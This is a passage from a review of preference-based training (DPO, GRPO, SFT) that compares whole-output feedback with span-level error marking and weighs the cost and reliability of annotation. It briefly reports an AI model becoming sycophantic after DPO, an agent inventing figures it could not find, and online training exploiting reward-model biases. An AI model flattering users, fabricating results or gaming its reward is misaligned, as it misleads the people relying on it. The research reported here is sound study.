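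The online version had no additional human feedback, so the researchers looked for another source of the gain. Their experiments gave evidence against the idea that new samples help in themselves. They think that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the preferences from less data and then guide the language model. If so, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this with two-word summaries, where online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%, and with normal-length summaries scored by their overlap with a hidden reference text, where it brought no gain.

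The two-word result would also make sense if online training helped by solving the attribution problem, because two words leave little to attribute. The overlap test distinguishes the explanations better, because its summaries were long enough to make attribution difficult and online training still didn't help. But the reward model had no access to the reference text, so its scores may have been too poor to be useful.

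Online training doesn't always work better than offline training. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested both on a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, in a small experiment that covered only Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. Zhang et al. suspect that online training exploited the reward model's biases.

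### DPO after SFT in full training recipes

Developers of open models often report that DPO still improves a model when more SFT no longer does. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on reasoning written by the larger model Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse. The developers then paired the same kind of reasoning, as the preferred output, with much weaker reasoning, and DPO on these pairs improved the model. This approach follows *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two outputs in a pair, even if neither is good enough to imitate.

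The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how DPO on the same Olmo pairs at first lowered another model's accuracy on standard tests to below that of the SFT model. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, or experts. During earlier training, a balancing mechanism had kept any expert from getting too many tokens. Leaving this mechanism on during DPO changed the first-choice expert for 54% of tokens. Turning it off reduced that to 5%, and DPO then improved the answers without harming reasoning. From the first run alone, a developer could easily have blamed the labels for the drop in accuracy.

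The contrast between a strong and a weak model isn't always enough to produce a large gain. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), DPO on a mixed preference dataset raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Five datasets that each used a single pair of models to write the outputs raised it by only 0.55 points on average. Gains can also be modest when SFT has already solved most of a task. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), DPO mainly made a 4-billion-parameter model for formal reasoning more reliable. The model solved 7,213 problems at least once both after SFT and after DPO, another 25 only after DPO, and 8 only after SFT.

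DPO can also do better than filtering on the same samples. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott had two models write 64 answers to each prompt and scored the answers with a reward model. They then trained the models with SFT on only the best answer, or with DPO on the best answer paired with a much worse one. In the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on one language at a time, SFT lowered the average score over seven languages by 0.8 points and DPO raised it by 0.7. In the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 6.1 points and DPO left it almost unchanged. But the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO, which may explain some of the drop in SFT's scores.

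For code, the value of DPO may depend on the task. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni et al., 2025) found that SFT was enough when a best solution could be verified, as with correctness and security. DPO after SFT helped with efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where a better solution than the preferred one may exist. The paper's explanation is the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability to the model's own most likely output. That helps if this output is more efficient than the preferred one, but not if the preferred one was already correct. The results don't favour this explanation over the attribution argument, from which we would also expect this pattern, since a bug is usually local while efficiency often depends on the whole program.

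In translation, whole-output feedback also beat SFT when the Amazon team changed the preference loss and when Ramos and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

A successful DPO stage can still reinforce unintended behavior, because a label on a whole output doesn't identify which parts the model should learn from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through training. The rate at which the model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Pairs chosen only because a stronger model had written one of the outputs increased this rate more than pairs that a language model had judged. The developers wanted the model to learn the stronger model's reasoning, but whole-output labels also reward the stronger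 model's other habits.

### One reward for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning from final-answer checks is the clearest success for whole-output feedback. A program scores each answer 1 or 0, and every token in the answer gets that score. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes finishing post-training with a version of GRPO, using only prompts whose answers a program could check, to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model's scores had not levelled off when reinforcement learning ended. Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a large-scale example of this approach.

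This can work because the model answers each prompt several times. In the version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Suppose a model answers the train question eight times, giving the right answer, 15:55, twice and 15:45 six times. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in a right answer gets +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. The opening "It arrives at" occurs in all eight answers, so its total is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The total is +1.5 for "15:55" and −1.5 for "15:45". If one right answer and three wrong ones mention platform 2, the total for "platform 2" is also zero.

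Over many samples, the average total for a token $a$ in a given context is proportional to

$$P(a)\,\big[P(\text{right} \mid a) - P(\text{right})\big]$$

Training therefore favours a token only if answers containing it succeed more often than the rest. In any one group, the wrong token can still get credit by chance. If platform 2 happened to appear in both right answers and only two wrong ones, its total would be +1.

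Eight answers to one prompt are far too few to detect small effects. Suppose a quarter of all answers are right, half contain a certain token, and answers with the token are right 10 percentage points more often than those without it. It would take about 300 answers for this difference to be twice its standard error. But training combines evidence from many prompts and updates, so it doesn't need to detect the effect from one prompt alone. Lanchantin and colleagues found no further gain from more than eight answers per prompt.

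Large groups may not be essential either. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO with two answers per prompt is equivalent to online DPO. In the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, the two methods performed about equally well, and pairing every right answer with every wrong one made little difference. In online training, the incidental differences change with each new pair, so wrong credit can average out, whereas a fixed pair repeats the same differences every time the model trains on it.

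Making whole-output feedback work takes a lot of computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and at least 8 more to generate answers. When they mixed the two tasks, they had to skip about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the answers to each prompt were either all right or all wrong. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott generated 1.28 million answers per language for their DPO pairs. The computation required is one reason developers usually leave reinforcement learning until last. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls it the most expensive and fragile stage, and recommends SFT first so that the model can produce attempts worth grading.

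The method also depends on a good check. When Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model to train only on user requests, the model's score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Even with reliable checks on mathematics, the model's next-token choices became much less varied during training.

### Experiments that tell the causes apart

An experiment that measures how much attribution matters has to change which parts of the output the feedback refers to and keep everything else the same. Other experiments can keep giving feedback on the whole output and change another possible cause of the small gains.

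| Comparison | What differs | Expected result if attribution is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same pairs with and without error masks | Whether training knows where the faults are | The masks bring a large gain |
| True span marks and shuffled ones | Whether the marks are in the right places | Shuffling removes most of the gain |
| Accurate and unreliable whole-output labels | How often the labels are right | DPO still fails with accurate labels |
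| On-policy and off-policy outputs with whole-output labels | Which model wrote the outputs | Little difference |

The first comparison supports attribution as an explanation, since Mask-DPO, which adds masking, was more accurate than DPO when trained on the same pairs. The third is evidence against attribution being the main cause in Ye and colleagues' experiments, since accurate labels were enough to make DPO work there.

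Shuffling the marks is a stricter test than masking. A mask changes how many tokens the loss covers and the size of the update, as well as its direction. Shuffling moves the marks to random places in the same output but keeps their number and length, so only their accuracy changes. With TWA, the first mark would have to stay near its original position, because the method stops imitating an output there and moving the mark would also change how much text the model imitates.

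For the last comparison, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott retrained the 9-billion-parameter model on answers from the 3-billion-parameter one. When they trained on all languages together, the average gain from DPO fell from 0.4 to 0.2 points, while SFT on the best answers went from no change to a loss of 6.8 points. They attribute the difference to the source of the answers, but the smaller model's answers may also have been worse. A cleaner test would match the two sets of answers for quality.

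The causes can also interact, so the most informative experiment would test both on-policy and off-policy pairs with each kind of label, whole-output and span. The Mask-DPO experiments cover three of these four combinations. Adding the fourth, whole-output labels on another model's answers, would show whether finer labels help as much when the outputs are off-policy.

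## What finer labels cost and how far they can be trusted

Any method that learns from spans needs a person or a model to mark them, so whether finer labels are worthwhile also depends on how much the marking costs and how often it is correct.

### Annotators' time

CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators judging pairs of long answers. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked spans in both answers and gave reasons for them. A pair had about ten marked spans, so each span added about 3.5 seconds, barely enough time to highlight the words. The marking probably saved time on the comparison, because an annotator who has just marked the faults in two answers can choose between them faster.

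The researchers think the marks added little time because the plain comparison already required annotators to read a difficult question and two long answers closely and work out what was wrong with each. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an annotator has to find a hallucination (an invented fact) before labeling a text as containing one.

But marking the span of every error takes more work than flagging an answer as faulty, because the annotator has to read to the end instead of stopping at the first error. An annotator who scores an answer from a general impression may not look for particular errors at all.

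Finer labels compare less favourably on other tasks. Wu and colleagues found that annotators spent about six minutes per question whether they ranked answers or marked errors. In that time, they could rank four answers or mark errors in one and rewrite it. The finer feedback therefore took four times as long per answer, though part of that time went into the rewriting.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full MQM annotation of a translation can cost up to ten times as much as a simple score from 0 to 100, because classifying each error takes time and trained experts can cost twice as much as other translators. In the paper's own scheme, annotators mark errors without classifying them, then give an overall score. This cut the median time per paragraph from 38 to 29 seconds and doesn't require MQM experts.

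### Wrong marks or missing marks

CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their annotators judge the same 100 items. Agreement on which answer was better was moderate, with a Fleiss κ of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer is equally likely to win, two annotators with that κ agree on about 74% of pairs. Agreement on exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible.

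CH-Wang and colleagues think agreement was low because the marks are incomplete, not because many of them are wrong. They hadn't asked annotators to mark every fault, so two people could mark different faults and still accept each other's marks.

They didn't test this, but Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, ran a suitable experiment on translations. Professional translators reviewed existing error marks without knowing where they came from, and could delete, change or add to them. The ranges below cover two language pairs, and the last column gives newly marked errors as a share of those already marked.

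| Marks under review | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 10–11% | 6–8% | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's | 21–25% | 12–13% | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system's | 25–29% | 23–28% | 48% | 174–202% |
| Random words, marked as major errors | 71–82% | 4–5% | 13–25% | – |

First-pass marks are incomplete. When translators reviewed their own marks, they found that their first pass had caught only 69–75% of the errors they accepted in the end. They also kept or adjusted 75–79% of another translator's marks, roughly as the explanation predicts.

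But they deleted the rest, so some of the disagreement is real. The table may even understate the disagreement, because a few translators seem to have trusted any marks they were shown, including randomly placed ones. Reviewing also raised agreement only a little. Two translators' first marks had a character-level F1 of 31 to 35 out of 100 against each other, which rose to 36 to 39 after both had reviewed a set of marks.

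Annotators also miss indisputable errors. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, annotators marked the random words in 76% of cases under MQM and in 56% under the simpler scheme. When annotators annotated the same translations again two months later, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with one they had marked before.

Annotators agree more on some kinds of fault than on others. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026) had four annotators mark problems in the related-work sections of research papers. On ten shared documents, average pairwise agreement (κ) was 0.83 for badly formatted citations but 0.33 for poor coherence.

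Annotators agree more easily on larger units. Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely chose the same span boundaries, but they agreed on whether a sentence was false 92% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach, however, when most sentences contain no error. Two annotators who each flagged 5% of sentences at random would agree on about 90%.

Whole-output judgements aren't necessarily more consistent than span labels. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports agreement on the English–German WMT marks from 2020 and 2021, the years Zhang and colleagues used for training. Krippendorff's α for spans was 0.46 and 0.50, well above chance, while Cohen's κ for whole segments was only 0.21 and 0.23. Both statistics correct for chance agreement, but they aren't directly comparable.

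### What each kind of mistake does to training

Marking good text as an error teaches the model to avoid it. An unmarked error does harm only if the training method treats unmarked text as correct, as TWA does for everything before the first marked error.

Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are wrong and an annotator marks 7 of those 10. A method that imitates every unmarked sentence then learns from 93 sentences, about 3% of which are wrong. Plain SFT would learn from all 100, 10% of which are wrong. Incomplete marks are therefore still useful, but some errors remain in the unmarked text.

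With two annotators, a developer can keep only the marks they share or keep every mark from either. If each independently finds 70% of the errors, keeping only shared marks removes most of the wrong marks but leaves about half of the errors unmarked. Keeping every mark catches 91% of the errors but also keeps both annotators' mistakes. Keeping only shared marks makes sense if the annotators disagree mostly because of wrong marks, and keeping every mark makes sense if they disagree mostly because of missed errors.

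Missed faults do less harm when preference pairs are made by editing an answer. An unmarked fault stays in both versions, so its gradients largely cancel and training does little to encourage or discourage it.

### How well models mark errors

Models can mark text far more cheaply than people. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), having crowdworkers mark short reports generated from data cost about $500 per 1,000 reports, while OpenAI's o3-mini did the same work for $3.60.

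Accuracy is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could mark errors in new translations when given human-marked translations of the same source text as examples. Human annotators had marked only 14% of the characters it marked (precision), and it found only 29% of the characters they had marked (recall), for a character-level F1 of 19. A model fine-tuned for the task did worse.

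Later results are better. Kasner and colleagues tested six prompted models on translations from the 2024 WMT competition. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to decide which kinds of error a Qwen3 model should look for in each translation.

| Who marked the errors | Translations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with examples | WMT 2023 | 14 | 29 | 19 |
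| o3-mini | WMT 2024 | 17–29 | 16–28 | 16–28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WMT 2024 | 23–33 | 34–47 | 26–37 |
| Qwen3-8B | WMT 2023, Zh–En | 18 | 54 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B with selected error types | WMT 2023, Zh–En | 22 | 70 | 34 |
| A second professional translator | WMT 2023 news | – | – | 31–35 |

For the 2024 translations, only the lower figures require the model and the person to agree on severity. The Qwen3 rows count words instead of characters. Allowing for these differences, the best models now agree with a human annotator about as well as two professionals agree with each other.

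That is a low standard, and agreement doesn't show who is right. Kasner and colleagues therefore checked samples of marks on the data-based reports by hand and judged 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the crowdworkers' marks fully correct.

Models also tend to mark too many errors. Professional translators found nothing wrong with 66% of the 2024 translations, while the six models left between 6% and 50% unmarked. Xu and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-8B a longer list of error types raised its recall to 77% but lowered its precision to 11%. Training on such marks would penalise a lot of text that people consider acceptable.

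Even a correct mark can be ambiguous if the model identifies an error only by quoting the faulty text. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, found that 21% of the marked errors in a set of German translations were strings that occurred more than once, such as punctuation marks and short common words. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to also quote the neighbouring words, and it was competitive with xCOMET, a strong specialised system.

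More recent models have trouble locating faults in long records of an AI agent's work, but their results depend heavily on how they check the record. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave whole records to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human annotators had also flagged 26–34% of the steps that these models flagged in research tasks, and 0–7% in longer programming tasks. When GPT-5.4 judged the steps one at a time, with a separate check of the whole record, the figures rose to 82% and 86%. These figures don't count faults that the models missed. The researchers also work for Deepchecks, which developed the step-by-step method.

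A developer can also combine human and automatic annotation. When Riley and colleagues' translators started from automatic marks instead of from nothing, their final marks generally agreed better with carefully reviewed human ones, and the work took 2–12% less time. Labels don't always need exact boundaries, since Mask-DPO used labels from a model that judged whole sentences.

### Faults with no clear location

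Omissions are the clearest example of an error that finer labels can't locate in the output. In Wu and colleagues' data, 75% of the answers lacked information they should have contained. Annotators could mark the missing facts in the source passages but not in the answer. Kocmi and colleagues gave annotators a special tag for omissions, and the WMT task that Juraska and colleagues entered excludes omissions. None of these conventions identifies a token to make less likely, because the model's mistake was to move on too soon, and the next word it wrote may have been fine.

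Other faults involve distant parts of a text. If a translation gives one person two different names, either name might be fine on its own. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) have a model decide which version fits the rest of the document and mark every occurrence of the other. Some of these errors have no single position, so the system leaves them out of its list of spans. Al Sikaiti and Kochmar treat their marks for poor coherence as approximate regions.

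Which words count as wrong can also depend on the correction the annotator has in mind. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben", using a verb for typing something in. The annotator wanted "bin … eingetreten" and marked both "habe" and "eingegeben", so one mistake counted as two errors. But "habe … betreten" is also good German, and with that correction only "eingegeben" is wrong.

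Sometimes the cause comes well before the visible error. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. Judging each step separately revealed the invented figures and a badly formatted command, but only checking the whole record revealed the poor search and the repeated use of tools that weren't working. Penalising the invented figures might stop the agent from giving those particular numbers, but wouldn't teach it to search better.

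### When a coarse label is the better purchase

Annotators can't consistently mark spans for problems such as missing information, tone and overall structure, so a developer gains little by paying for span labels in these cases. Paying for step labels also gains little when a program can check the final answer, because that check is cheap and reliable, while judgements of individual steps may be neither. In the VeriGate experiments, training on final answers alone worked better than training on step scores alone.

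Price matters most when only scarce experts can mark the errors. If marking a translation costs ten times as much as scoring one, the budget for scoring 1,000 translations covers marking only 100. The marks would have to be very accurate, and the training method would have to use them well, to make up for the smaller variety of translations.

When annotators have to read closely anyway, it makes sense to ask them for both an overall judgement and marked spans. In Kocmi and colleagues' simpler scheme, annotators gave the damaged translation a lower overall score than the original in 86% of cases, although they marked the nonsense in only 56%. Their overall scores also matched the WMT experts' judgements better than totals calculated from their marks did. At the speeds that CH-Wang and colleagues measured, 100 hours of work would produce about 860 plain comparisons, or about 790 that also have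 marked spans.
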